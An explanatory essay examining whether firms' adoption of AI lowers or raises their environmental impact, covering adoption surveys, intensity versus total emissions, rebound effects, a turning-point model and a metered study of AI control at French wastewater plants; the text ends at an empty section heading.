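# Does firms' adoption of AI raise or lower their environmental performance?

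## What the question means: adoption, performance and the boundary of the firm

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to run machinery, forecast demand, plan deliveries, design products and write documents. Many studies by economists and management researchers conclude that companies become cleaner when they use AI. How reliable that conclusion is depends on what the researchers counted as using AI and which environmental measure they used.

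Take an imagined factory that fires ceramic tiles in electric kilns. It makes a million boxes of tiles a year and uses 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per box. The owner installs an AI system that reads the kiln sensors, predicts the temperature some minutes ahead and trims the power to match. Electricity use falls to 9 kWh per box. The kilns also stop less often, and the factory now makes and sells 1.2 million boxes a year at the old price. The AI model runs on a cloud company's servers, which draw an extra 25,000 kWh a year to serve it. Because the new system logs energy use hour by hour, the owner can publish a fuller sustainability report, and a rating agency raises the company's grade for environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. If every kWh causes 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide (CO2), the figures before and after look like this:

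| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions per box | 4.0 kg | 3.6 kg | 10% better |
| The factory's total emissions | 4,000 tonnes | 4,320 tonnes | 8% worse |
| The cloud company's emissions for this customer | 0 | 10 tonnes | worse |
| ESG rating | BBB | A | better |

A researcher could correctly conclude that AI made the factory greener, judging by emissions per box or the rating, or that it made the factory less green, judging by total emissions.

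### What counts as AI adoption

AI adoption is the use of AI in a firm's own operations. A firm can mention AI in its annual report, hold AI patents or sell AI software without having adopted it. In its 2021 survey, Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, counted an enterprise as a user if it had at least one of seven technologies: text mining, speech recognition, language generation, image recognition, machine learning for data analysis, AI-based automation of workflows or decisions, and machines that move by observing their surroundings (*Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises*, 2024). Adoption by this definition covers technologies as different as self-driving forklifts and programs that transcribe phone calls.

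It helps to separate predictive AI that controls a process from generative AI used in the office, because the environmental effects of the first are much easier to trace. Predictive AI learns from past measurements to forecast a quantity such as the temperature of a kiln, and a controller or an operator acts on the forecast. When it runs a furnace or a cooling plant, it changes energy use directly, and an engineer can check the result on a meter. Generative AI produces text, images or computer code on request. It may shorten an office task, but any effect on the firm's use of fuel or materials comes through decisions that people make later. The two can overlap, since an engineer can ask a language model to write control code.

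### How many firms use AI, and for what

About one in five firms in the EU and the US use AI, according to official surveys. The EU share was 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), up from 7.7% in 2021, according to *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an overview from the EU's open-data portal, data.europa.eu. For the US, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 19.8% for early May 2026, and TechInformed, a trade news site, cites a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper with a figure of just over 21% for the second quarter. The EU and US figures are similar partly by coincidence, because the EU survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten people and the US one includes them. In Finland the share reached 55% in spring 2026, 17 percentage points more than a year before, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises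 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), so the EU average for 2025 is probably already too low.

Few of these firms use AI to make things. Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, an American research group, found that 10% of firms said yes to the narrow question in September and 17.3% to the broad one in November. The 10% includes service firms, such as a law firm that drafts contracts with AI, so it overstates use in factories. For manufacturing, Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, found that the reported rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, between the two series. This implies that about 4.7% of American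 manufacturers were using AI in production in 2025, compared with about 12% that reported using it in any business function under the new wording.

The European figures are older. In 2021, fewer than 10% of manufacturers used any AI, and 40% of those used it in production processes, so under 4% of all manufacturers used AI in production.

Much of the rest of firms' AI use is in office work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a Census Bureau survey of American businesses. Those with AI use it most often in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%), and least often in production, distribution and sourcing. Writing and editing was the most common task that workers gave to generative AI, at 85%. The common uses look similar in the EU, where about 12% of all companies use AI for text mining,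 10% to generate images, video or audio, and 9% to generate text, speech or code. More than 60% of EU information and communication companies use AI, compared with generally less than 12% in construction and transport. Electricity and other utilities are the main heavy emitters with a high adoption rate, at 34%.

Adoption figures also depend on whether firms or workers are counted. About 18% of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but the share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's November 2025 survey of executives implies that 78% of the labour force works at a firm that uses AI. Allen attributes most of the gap between such surveys to which firms they sample and how they weight them, since large firms adopt more and employ most people. Executives may also feel pressure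 to report AI use. A wider definition raises the share too. In a Eurobarometer survey from October 2026, 42% of small and mid-sized EU firms reported using AI or "algorithmic management" (digital systems that help managers schedule and assess staff). Most of those users called their use limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

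For research on the environment, the date of the data matters as much as the definition. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that fewer than 6% of American firms in 2018 used any of five technologies: automated guided vehicles, machine learning, machine vision, language processing and voice recognition. A study whose data stop before 2022 covers that earlier group of adopters, so it provides little evidence about a firm whose marketing department started using a chatbot in 2025.

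### Tonnes, intensity, scopes and ratings

A firm's environmental performance is its effect on the environment through its emissions, waste, pollution and use of energy, materials and water. Research has concentrated on a small part of this. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects. Energy use and CO2 made up 72% of the sample, and fewer than 5% of the studies dealt with water.

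Absolute emissions are the total tonnes of greenhouse gas that a firm emits in a period. Emission intensity is emissions divided by output. An engineer at the tile factory would divide by boxes of tiles. A researcher comparing hundreds of firms usually divides by revenue, because tiles and insurance policies cannot be added together. If a box sells for €10, the factory's intensity falls from 400 to 360 tonnes per million euros of revenue. If the owner had also raised the price by 5% and sold the same number of boxes, intensity would have fallen to 343 with no further change in the kilns. Intensity still helps to show whether the process improved. But warming depends on total emissions, which can rise at a growing firm even if its intensity falls every year.

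Company carbon accounts also divide emissions by where they occur. Scope 1 covers the firm's own sources, such as a gas boiler or a delivery van. Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, chiefly electricity, and Scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain and its products. The tile kilns run on bought electricity, so their 4,320 tonnes belong to Scope 2. The 10 tonnes at the cloud company belong to the tile maker's Scope 3. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting framework for companies, puts emissions from most bought AI services in Scope 3, under purchased goods and services, whereas a firm that hosts its own models counts the emissions as part of its own computing. If the tile maker moved its model from the cloud to a server in the factory, its Scope 2 emissions would rise and its Scope 3 emissions would fall, even if the model used the same amount of electricity.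 The firm's environmental performance would then appear to worsen on any measure that covered only Scopes 1 and 2.

Emissions from purchased AI can be small compared with a factory's, and uncertain. In the framework's example, a company spends $100,000 a year on one of the most advanced commercial models. Its estimated emissions are 13.4 tonnes based on spending alone, 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes using the volume of text processed and modelled energy use, and 3.2 to 4.5 tonnes using the provider's own figures. According to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), published carbon assessments of AI rarely quantify Scope 3 emissions, which include those from manufacturing the hardware.

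An ESG rating is a commercial score of a firm's environmental, social and governance conduct or risk. Rating agencies base it largely on what firms disclose, and it does not measure a physical quantity. The tile maker's rating rose because the company published more, but a better board or a safer workplace could also have raised its overall score.

### How the firm studies make their comparisons

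Firms that use AI differ from other firms in many other ways. Software companies, for example, adopt AI earlier than cement works and burn much less fuel. Anyone who simply compared users with non-users would mistake this difference between industries for an effect of AI. Most researchers who study firms try to avoid this error with a panel study, which follows many firms over several years. The firms are usually listed Chinese companies, which limits how far the results apply to small firms or to other countries.

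Panel studies use regression, a statistical equation that relates an outcome (here an environmental measure) to AI adoption and other factors. A firm fixed effect is a term in that equation that gives each firm its own baseline. It removes stable differences between firms, so the estimate depends on how each firm changed rather than how it compares with other firms. A year fixed effect removes whatever affected all firms at once, such as a jump in energy prices. With both included, the regression tests whether a firm's emissions fell more than usual when its use of AI rose more than usual.

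He and Yang, in *Do Sectoral AI Adoption Rates Reduce Carbon Intensity?*, apply the method to industries instead of firms, using Eurostat data from 31 European countries for 2021 and 2023. They relate the share of enterprises using AI to emissions per euro of output, with fixed effects for each of 327 country-industry combinations and for the year. One extra percentage point of AI use was associated with 0.25% lower intensity. The standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.8% lower to 0.3% higher, so the data are consistent with a useful reduction or with none. The study covers only two survey years, and industry averages can hide what happens inside individual plants. It also doesn't show whether total emissions rose or fell, because it measures emissions per euro of output.

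With two groups of firms and two dates, the same reasoning becomes a subtraction called difference-in-differences. Suppose a group of firms adopted AI in 2021, and their average emissions fell from 100,000 tonnes in 2020 to 94,000 in 2024. Over the same period, average emissions at firms that never adopted AI fell from 80,000 tonnes to 78,000. The estimated effect of AI is the adopters' cut of 6,000 tonnes minus the other firms' cut of 2,000, or a cut of 4,000 tonnes. Comparing only the 2024 levels would make AI look harmful, because the adopters emit more. Looking only at the adopters would credit AI with the whole 6,000-tonne cut, although the other firms also cut emissions without it.

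The estimate holds only if the adopters would have followed the same path as the other firms had they not adopted AI. If the adopters also bought new furnaces in 2021, the 4,000 tonnes include the furnaces' effect. Fixed effects would not remove it, because they account only for stable differences between firms.

### Three levels of effect

A panel of adopting and non-adopting firms can at best measure what happens inside those firms. For effects elsewhere, researchers often use a three-level framework that Kaack and others set out in 2022 for greenhouse gas emissions and that Luna Carmeno and colleagues extend to other environmental effects.

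Computing-related effects come from training and running AI models and from the life cycle of the hardware. The cloud company's 10 tonnes are an effect of this kind. Application effects are the immediate results of a particular use, such as the kWh saved on each box of tiles. System-level effects come from wider changes in behaviour, markets or institutions. They include the rebound effect, the part of an expected saving that disappears because greater efficiency leads to more activity.

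The tile factory makes the extra 200,000 boxes itself, but their effect on the world's emissions belongs to the system level because it depends on who would otherwise have supplied the buyers. If the boxes replace those of a rival that emits 4 kg per box, the rival's emissions fall by 800 tonnes, and the total for both factories and the cloud company falls by 470 tonnes. If they meet new demand, the total rises by 330 tonnes. The adopting firm's own accounts are the same in both cases.

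Most of the literature does not go this far. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that 58% of the environmental studies in their review looked at applications and only 11% at the wider system. Of the application studies, 92% were positive about AI's effect, compared with 69% of those on computing and 53% of those on the system. These percentages reflect each study's overall judgement and do not measure the size of any effect. The share is high for applications partly because many of those studies present technologies intended to save energy, such as smart electricity grids. Their success is weak evidence about the sales, marketing and writing tasks for which most adopting firms now use AI.

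## How AI could lower or raise a firm's environmental impact

A firm's total emissions equal its output multiplied by its emission intensity, and AI can change both. At the tile factory, AI reduced emissions per box but increased output by a larger proportion, so total emissions rose.

Suppose AI cuts a firm's emissions per unit of output by 6% while output grows by a fraction g. Total emissions are then (1 + g) × 0.94 times the old total, so they fall only if g is less than 0.06 ÷ 0.94, or about 6.4%. The limit is slightly above 6% because the extra units are also made at the lower emissions rate. Total emissions fall by 2.2% if output grows by 4%, but rise by 3.4% if it grows by 10%.

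If a firm cuts its emissions intensity by a fraction η, its total emissions rise only if output grows by more than η ÷ (1 − η). *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for energy. A firm that halves its intensity could double its output before emissions rose, but one that cuts intensity by 2% could grow by only 2.04%, which many companies exceed in an ordinary year.

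The rebound effect includes only the growth in energy use that the efficiency gain itself causes. In *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015) express it as a percentage of the forecast saving. If a new air conditioner should save 10 kWh a year, but its owner runs it more and uses an extra 1 kWh, the rebound is 10%.

In the example above, the forecast saving is 6% of emissions. If AI caused all of the 4% growth, the firm saves only 2.2% and the rebound is 63%. If AI caused 10% growth instead, the rebound is 157%. Economists call anything over 100% "backfire", because energy use or emissions end up higher than before. The rebound also depends on how much of the growth AI caused. If output would have grown by 2% without AI, and AI raised that to 4%, the rebound drops from 63% to 31%, although the firm's emissions are the same.

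### What decides how much output grows

Saving energy alone rarely gives a firm much reason to expand. If energy makes up a tenth of the cost of a box of tiles, a 10% energy saving lowers the total cost by 1%. If the owner passes this on to buyers, and sales rise by 2% for every 1% off the price, output grows by about 2%. Output would have to grow by 11.1% to cancel out a 10% cut in emissions per box, so total emissions still fall. But if the AI system also reduces downtime, labour and scrap, so that the whole cost falls by 10%, the same response from buyers raises sales by about 20% and emissions by 8%.

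Studies of ordinary efficiency improvements are an uncertain guide to AI. Gillingham and colleagues separate a pure gain in energy efficiency from one that comes with other changes to a product or its cost. AI adoption usually belongs to the second group. They found little support for backfire in existing research but warned that economists know little about rebound through innovation and productivity growth, which are the reasons many firms buy AI.

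Some uses of AI increase sales without making production more efficient. Sales and marketing is the most common use among American firms with AI, and an advertising model that helps a factory sell more tiles doesn't change its kilns. The break-even growth rate is then zero, because every extra box of tiles adds to the factory's emissions. Of the system-level studies that Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed, 40% looked at how AI changes consumer behaviour, for example through targeted advertising.

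Buyers also respond differently to lower costs from one industry to another. Cheaper heating does not make a company want many more offices, whereas cheaper freight makes it worthwhile to ship more goods. One model of American energy use accounts for this difference. In it, full adoption of AI lowers the energy use that AI could affect by about 5% in commercial buildings, but raises it by about 28% in industry and 32% in commercial transport.

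These are scenarios rather than measurements. No estimates of AI's own rebound exist for these sectors, so He and colleagues used estimates for other technologies and scaled the response by a factor of 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings and 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport. Energy use starts to rise when the factor reaches about 0.8, so these ranges largely determine which sectors save energy. The size of the effect is even less certain, because rebound studies mostly report the share of a saving that is lost, not percentage growth. When He and colleagues converted one into the other, the estimated national increase halved, from about 630 to 320 terawatt-hours a year.

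### The proposed channels, and where they can break

The most direct way for AI to lower a firm's environmental impact per unit of output is to control a process more tightly. *Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators of French wastewater plants keep a safety margin when they can't predict conditions. A good forecast lets them run with a smaller margin. The saving disappears if the margin was already small or if staff keep overriding the system. Lower costs could also lead a firm such as a tile maker to produce more, offsetting some of the saving. This is less of a concern for wastewater plants, because a town doesn't produce more sewage when treatment gets cheaper.

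AI can also forecast demand, so that a firm buys less surplus, holds less stock and throws less away. *Artificial Intelligence and the twin transition* (Bohnsack, Pinkse and Reischauer, 2026) cites the hotel Hilton Tokyo Bay, which used an AI system to track food waste and claimed a 30% reduction, equivalent to more than 17,000 meals a year. Most of the emissions from growing and transporting that food occur outside the hotel, so a study limited to Scope 1 and 2 emissions would miss most of the benefit.

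Better stock management can also increase sales. Bohnsack and colleagues give the example of Unilever, whose AI tools reportedly raised retailers' sales by 15–35% and made its ice cream cabinets more energy-efficient. Emissions per ice cream would have to fall by 13% to keep total emissions constant after a 15% rise in ice cream sales, and by 26% after a 35% rise.

A third proposal is that AI helps managers move capital and labour to more productive uses. The firm then earns more from the same inputs, and its emissions per euro of revenue fall. But the most profitable use may not be the cleanest. For example, moving workers from packing to a second kiln raises both revenue and energy use. In offices, saving time often doesn't save energy. As He and colleagues point out, when someone finishes a report early, the heating and lighting run as before unless the company also cuts its floor space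 or opening hours.

AI might also speed up green innovation, the development of technology meant to reduce environmental harm. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Empowerment and Carbon Emission Performance*, expect firms to use AI to search patents and scientific papers for low-carbon ideas and to test designs in simulation. An invention reduces emissions only if it works and someone installs it. A firm may patent a process and never use it. If it sells a more efficient boiler, the reduction appears in its customers' emissions, while its own factory emissions rise with sales.

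Monitoring works on a shorter timescale. Software that reads meters and flags anomalies can reveal a leaking valve or an oven left on. Li and colleagues also argue that governance matters because a firm that closely tracks and discloses its emissions faces a larger penalty for exceeding a limit, so its managers try harder to stay below it. This requires a manager with the authority to act and a penalty large enough to matter. Otherwise, the firm's reporting improves but its emissions don't fall. Reported emissions may even rise at first if the new system finds sources that the old accounts left out.

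Easier finance is the least direct of the proposed ways AI could change a firm's environmental impact. In *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Corporate ESG Performance*, a study of Chinese listed companies, Tian, Wang and Cai list looser financing constraints and greater transparency among the ways AI improves ESG performance. The idea is that lenders who understand a firm better, or expect it to earn more, will fund it on easier terms, so it can afford cleaner equipment. But the firm could also use the money to build a second factory, so the environmental effect depends on what it wanted to buy but couldn't afford.

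The channels also overlap. Better monitoring may persuade lenders to offer cheaper finance, which may in turn pay for green research. Adding up separate estimates of each channel would therefore count some of the reduction in environmental impact twice.

### A model with a turning point

Li and colleagues combine the output gain and the intensity gain in one model of a firm. Its two main equations, slightly condensed, are:

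Q = A^ρ × F(L, K)

E = κ × Q × e^(−λA)

Q is output, E is total emissions and A is how intensively the firm uses AI. F(L, K) is what its labour and capital would produce before the AI multiplier. A 1% increase in A raises output by ρ%. The constant κ is emissions per unit of output without the AI effect, and λ sets how fast AI reduces that rate.

If labour and capital are fixed, emission intensity, E ÷ Q = κe^(−λA), always falls as A increases. Total emissions are proportional to A^ρ × e^(−λA), and their proportional rate of change as A increases is ρ/A − λ, so they rise until A = ρ/λ and fall afterwards.

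With illustrative values of ρ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the turning point is at A = 3. Setting everything to 100 at A = 1 gives:

| AI use (A) | Output | Emission intensity | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 139 | 82 | 114 |
| 6 | 171 | 61 | 104 |
| 10 | 200 | 41 | 81 |

As A increases, intensity improves steadily, but total emissions rise until A = 3 and don't return to their starting level until A is nearly 7. A researcher who looked only at intensity would miss this increase. In the full model, firms don't know λ when they begin. They base their first estimate on vendors' claims and industry reports, try AI on a small scale and revise the estimate each year. If real firms behave this way, many could spend years in the range where total emissions rise with A.

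However, the shape of the curve comes largely from the choice of formulas. Li and colleagues assume that λ is positive, so AI cannot raise intensity in their model. They also use a power function for output and an exponential for intensity. Each further unit of AI therefore adds a smaller percentage to output than the last but cuts intensity by the same percentage, so emissions must eventually fall. If output grew as e^(ρA) instead, there would be no turning point, and emissions would rise indefinitely if ρ were larger than λ and fall from the start if it were smaller.

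The rising part is also flawed, because A^ρ is zero when A is zero, so a firm without AI produces and emits nothing. The model can therefore compare light users with heavy users, but not adopters with non-adopters. Replacing A with 1 + A in the output equation would fix this and move the turning point to ρ/λ − 1. If λ were larger than ρ, emissions would then fall from the first use of AI.

Intensity also has no lower limit, so with enough AI the firm's emissions approach zero, even if it burns gas to fire clay. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which models the world economy, instead assumes that AI can remove at most 10% of the emissions it acts on. This limit is based on a review of related studies, not a direct estimate. For a firm with the same limit, output growth of just over 11% would cancel the largest reduction AI could deliver. If output kept growing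 as A^ρ, total emissions might fall at first but would then rise without limit.

Three other simplifications matter. In the model, AI costs the firm money but causes no emissions of its own. The product's price is constant, so the firm can sell whatever it makes, and the model ignores how buyers respond. The derivation above also holds labour and capital fixed, whereas in the full model the firm chooses them along with AI to maximise profit, subject to a budget and an emissions cap. AI makes each worker and machine more productive, which is a reason to employ more of them, though paying for AI also uses up part of the budget. If the cap binds, total emissions equal the cap, so AI lets the firm produce more without emitting more, and emissions per unit of output fall.

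### Six kinds of effect

Output and intensity describe a firm that keeps doing the same thing. AI can also lead it to do something new, and Bohnsack and colleagues propose a typology that includes this. They distinguish direct effects on the task where the firm uses AI, indirect effects that build up later in its existing activities, and generative effects, which come from activities that were not feasible without AI. Each kind can lower or raise environmental harm. The tile factory could have all six:

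| Kind of effect | Lowers harm | Raises harm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | **Efficiency:** the kilns use 9 kWh per box instead of 10 | **Footprint:** the cloud servers use 25,000 kWh a year |
| Indirect | **Prebound:** operators learn from the system and reach 8.5 kWh, when the forecast was 9 | **Rebound:** lower costs lead the factory to make and sell more boxes |
| Generative | **Unlocking:** simulation makes it possible to develop a thinner tile that needs less clay and heat | **Path-escalating:** AI control makes it possible to sell giant tiles that need far more heat |

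Bohnsack and colleagues use "prebound" for savings that exceed the forecast. This is confusing because the term comes from housing research, where it refers to homes that use less energy before renovation than engineers calculate, so that renovation saves less than forecast. The evidence for savings beyond the forecast is thin. One of their examples is AMP, a recycling technology company that reports recovering more than 90% of reusable material with AI, against conventional rates of 43% for aluminium cans, 31% for glass and 5% for plastics. That would be a large improvement, but showing a prebound effect requires comparing the result with what AMP had expected its system to achieve.

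*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) describes several forms of rebound. Direct rebound occurs when people use more of the thing that became cheaper, and indirect rebound occurs when they spend the saving on something else. Economy-wide rebound comes from changes in other industries, and time rebound comes from what people do with the hours they save. A tile maker that spends its energy savings on business flights has an indirect rebound, but if it spends them on insulation, its emissions may end up lower than forecast.

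*Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's systemic environmental risks, reports that Meta's electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains because the gains encouraged new uses. The review also claims that firms "systematically" reinvest efficiency gains in expansion. Meta's experience is weak support for such a general claim, since its demand for AI would probably have grown quickly even without the efficiency gains.

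Rebound and path-escalating effects are hard to separate in practice. Bohnsack and colleagues' main example of path escalation is oil and gas exploration, where AI helps companies find and exploit reserves they could not reach before. AI also lowers the cost of pumping from existing fields, which *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) treats as a rebound effect because cheaper extraction can raise demand for oil and gas. A single system could have both effects. In their equation, He and colleagues separate the two by adding a term for energy use in entirely new activities, but they leave it at zero in their estimates because such activities take decades to develop.

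Bohnsack and colleagues also count law, consulting and finance firms as path-escalating when they replace human work with large AI models, since this creates energy use in sectors that had little computing before. AI plausibly does raise these firms' energy use, but the label seems too strong for most of them today. Even the highest estimate in the earlier accounting example was under 14 tonnes a year, far less than the impact of new oil fields.

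The six effects also appear at different times. Efficiency and footprint effects start soon after adoption, rebound and prebound effects build up over months or years, and new activities take longest. A study that follows firms for only a year or two after they adopt AI will therefore capture the efficiency gain more fully than the growth that may offset it.

Bohnsack and colleagues argue that whether AI lowers or raises a firm's environmental impact depends on how managers choose to use it, whereas He and colleagues mainly emphasize demand. Both can be right, but managers have less freedom where profit depends on volume. A tile maker that declines to expand may lose its customers to a rival with the same software. For oil, gas and mining companies, Bohnsack and colleagues recommend moving AI from exploration to tasks such as detecting methane leaks. They concede that this would be difficult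 because these companies compete on how much they extract.

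## Metered evidence from plants and buildings

Tighter process control has the best evidence of the proposed channels, because researchers can compare electricity meter readings from before and after a firm hands a process to AI. The largest such study, by Abitbol and colleagues, covers 164 French wastewater plants run by Veolia, a water and waste company. The data run from January 2022 to July 2025, by which time 139 of the plants had started using AI control. AI control cut electricity use by 5.4% when it ran all the time, but by 3.0% at the average plant that installed it.

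### Why operators use too much air

A wastewater plant relies on bacteria to break down pollution. The blowers that supply them with oxygen use about half of the plant's electricity. How much air the bacteria need depends on how much pollution arrives, but that changes quickly and operators can't predict it far enough ahead. Too little air can push ammonium above the legal limit, while too much mainly wastes electricity, so operators prefer to supply more than is needed.

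Before AI, the plants had automatic controllers that reacted to current sensor readings, using thresholds that engineers had set when each plant opened and rarely updated. The new system, from the French startup Purecontrol, forecasts the pollution load from sensor data, laboratory samples and weather forecasts, and adjusts the blowers in advance. It also takes electricity prices into account.

Abitbol and colleagues model the operator's choice simply. The operator sets an amount of air, a, before knowing how much the plant will need. Each unit of air costs p in electricity. Each surplus unit adds a penalty φ, for example because excess oxygen interferes with nitrate removal. Each missing unit carries a penalty ψ, which is larger than φ because a shortfall can put the plant in breach of the law.

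Now consider adding one more unit of air. It costs p for certain. If the plant already has enough air, which has probability F(a), it also costs φ. If the plant is short of air, which has probability 1 − F(a), it saves ψ. The operator should keep adding air until the expected cost equals the expected saving:

p + φ × F(a) = ψ × (1 − F(a))

F(a) = (ψ − p) ÷ (φ + ψ)

Suppose p is 1, φ is 1 and ψ is 19. Then F(a) is 18 ÷ 20, so the operator should supply enough air to meet the need 90% of the time. If the need is normally distributed with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, that takes 125.6 units, which is a safety margin of 25.6 units above the average need.

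If a better forecast halves the standard deviation to 10, the operator can meet the same 90% target with 112.8 units. Air use falls by 10%, which would lower the whole plant's electricity use by about 5%. The plant still runs short 10% of the time, but the average shortfall is half as large.

The model also explains why AI might respond to electricity prices. If the price p rises from 1 to 3 at peak hours, the target drops to 80% and the AI system needs to supply only 108.4 units. A controller with fixed thresholds would keep supplying the same amount.

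### How the study separates AI from other changes

Veolia began introducing the system in 2021 with a first wave of 50 plants, and AI first took control in October 2022. A second wave, with a target of about 500 plants, began in November 2023. Plants volunteered, but those in the second wave received AI in a nearly random order, apart from a rule that spread each batch across France. At most dates, the researchers could therefore compare plants that had AI with similar plants still waiting for it.

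For each plant, the researchers measure how electricity use changed from the last week before AI first ran to each of the next ten weeks. They subtract the average change over the same weeks at plants where AI had not yet run, then average the results and scale them to estimate the effect of running AI all the time. This is a form of difference-in-differences that uses only plants that have not yet run AI as the comparison group. A standard fixed-effects regression also compares against plants already using AI, which can distort the estimate if AI's effect grows over time. At these plants, the saving took about eight weeks to reach its full size.

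Outages provide another comparison. AI was off 42% of the time after installation. Lost internet connections, which should be unrelated to how much air a plant needs, account for only 30% of those hours. Plant managers had withheld permission in 46%, and Purecontrol's staff had taken over in the remaining 24%. People may intervene in difficult weeks, when electricity use would have been high anyway, and this would make AI look better than it is. Abitbol and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the weeks in which people had often overridden the system.

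| Change compared with plants still waiting for AI | Electricity | Emissions from electricity | Electricity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on all the time | −5.4% | −6.0% | −8.2% |
| AI on all the time, without weeks of frequent overrides | −4.4% | −4.9% | −6.9% |
| AI installed, whether on or off | −3.0% | −3.3% | −4.6% |

The bottom row is the best guide to what Veolia gained in practice, and it roughly matches what the top row implies, since 58% of 5.4% is 3.1%. The 95% range for the 5.4% electricity estimate is 2.1% to 8.7%, so removing the weeks with overrides changes the estimate by much less than its margin of error.

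The exact figure depends on whether the data are grouped by day, week or month. With daily data, the same method gives a saving of 1.5%, with an equally large standard error. Monthly data give 3.0%, which is not statistically significant either. Abitbol and colleagues prefer weekly data because daily electricity use is noisy and monthly data leave fewer plants to compare. A standard fixed-effects regression gives between 4.4% and 5.0% at all three frequencies. These results support a saving of a few per cent more firmly than they support 5.4%.

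Earlier and promotional figures were higher. *Investir dans l'IA au service de la durabilité* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026), which Veolia's institute published five months before the full study, gave a preliminary figure of nearly 10%. Purecontrol's *Optimizing wastewater treatment plants and networks with artificial intelligence* advertises a 25% cut in aeration time. If the blowers drew constant power, that would lower a plant's electricity use by about 12%, more than twice the measured saving.

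### Where the savings came from

Costs fell by more than electricity use because AI saved the most electricity when power was expensive. Consumption fell by 7.4% in peak hours and by a statistically insignificant 1.7% in off-peak hours. Concentrating the savings in peak hours did little extra for the climate, since French electricity is only about 5% more carbon-intensive then. During storms, plants with AI used more electricity than those without it in the hours of heaviest rain, but they returned to normal sooner, so the day's total rose much less.

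The fifth of plants that used the least electricity per cubic metre of water before adopting AI showed no significant saving. This fits the model, since their safety margins were probably already small. The other four-fifths all saved similar percentages.

Average ammonium in the treated water fell by 0.29 milligrams per litre from about 1.7, and nitrate fell by 0.51 from about 2.0, so the savings did not come from treating the water less thoroughly. Phosphate did not change significantly. The odds of meeting the ammonium limit rose by 79%. AI raised ammonium by 0.29 milligrams per litre at the tenth percentile, where it was already very low, but cut it by 0.71 at the ninetieth. A system that trims excess air in easy conditions and supplies more in hard ones should produce this pattern.

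In a standard fixed-effects regression, plants with AI installed but switched off used 2.8% more electricity than before they had it. Staff may have become less attentive or lost some of their skill, which is a different problem from the rebound effect described earlier.

The increase offsets much of the saving. In the same regression, a plant running AI full-time uses 5.6% less electricity than it would with AI off, but only 2.8% less than before installation. For a plant that runs AI 58% of the time, the saving compared with before installation is about 0.4%. But when Abitbol and colleagues account for weeks with frequent overrides, the increase shrinks to 1.5% and is no longer statistically significant. They conclude that most of the apparent increase reflects difficult weeks in which people chose to switch AI off. That is plausible, especially since their main method still finds a 3.0%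 saving after installation, but the data can't rule out a real increase of up to about 4% when AI is off.

### Cost per tonne and the footprint of the AI

Abitbol and colleagues estimate that AI cuts emissions at a cost of about −€6,300 per tonne of CO2, which means that the plant saves money as it cuts emissions. The calculation starts from average weekly savings of €199.40 and 22.8 kg of CO2 for a plant with AI always on:

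| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Electricity cost saved (€199.40 × 52) | €10,370 |
| Cost of the AI system | €2,800 |
| Net financial gain | €7,570 |
| CO2 avoided (22.8 kg × 52) | 1.19 tonnes |
| Cost per tonne avoided | about −€6,400 |

The result differs slightly from the published figure, probably because of rounding.

The figure is so large mainly because generating electricity in France emits very little CO2. A plant saves about 31.6 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a year, which avoids only 1.2 tonnes of emissions. At the 0.4 kg per kWh assumed for the tile factory, the same saving would avoid 12.6 tonnes. If power cost the same, the abatement cost would be about −€600 per tonne, which looks ten times less impressive even though the measure would avoid more than ten times as much CO2. For a measure that already pays for itself, reporting the money and the tonnes separately is more useful.

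The estimated cut of 22.8 kg a week is also uncertain. Its standard error is 18.9 kg, so the 95% range runs from an increase of 14 kg to a cut of 60 kg. The 6.0% reduction is statistically significant because it comes from a separate regression on percentage changes, which gives large plants no more weight than small ones.

Purecontrol runs its own servers, so the researchers could estimate how much electricity the AI uses. They put an upper limit of 35 to 49 MWh a year on all the servers, which support about 500 plants. That is 70 to 100 kWh per plant, or about 0.3% of the electricity that each plant saves. Purecontrol's internal assessment, which includes data collection and storage, gives 400 to 500 kWh per site, still less than 2% of the saving.

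The comparison is less favourable for emissions. A life-cycle estimate that includes extra equipment and installation comes to 250 to 400 kg of CO2-equivalent per plant each year, a fifth to a third of the 1,190 kg saved. Clean French electricity shrinks the saving but doesn't reduce the emissions from making routers and sensors in other countries. If the saving falls in proportion when AI runs only 58% of the time, the net benefit is about 290 to 440 kg a year. The estimate assumes that plants need new hardware, which Veolia and Purecontrol say was rare, but it leaves out raw material extraction and disposal.

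### What the wastewater result leaves open

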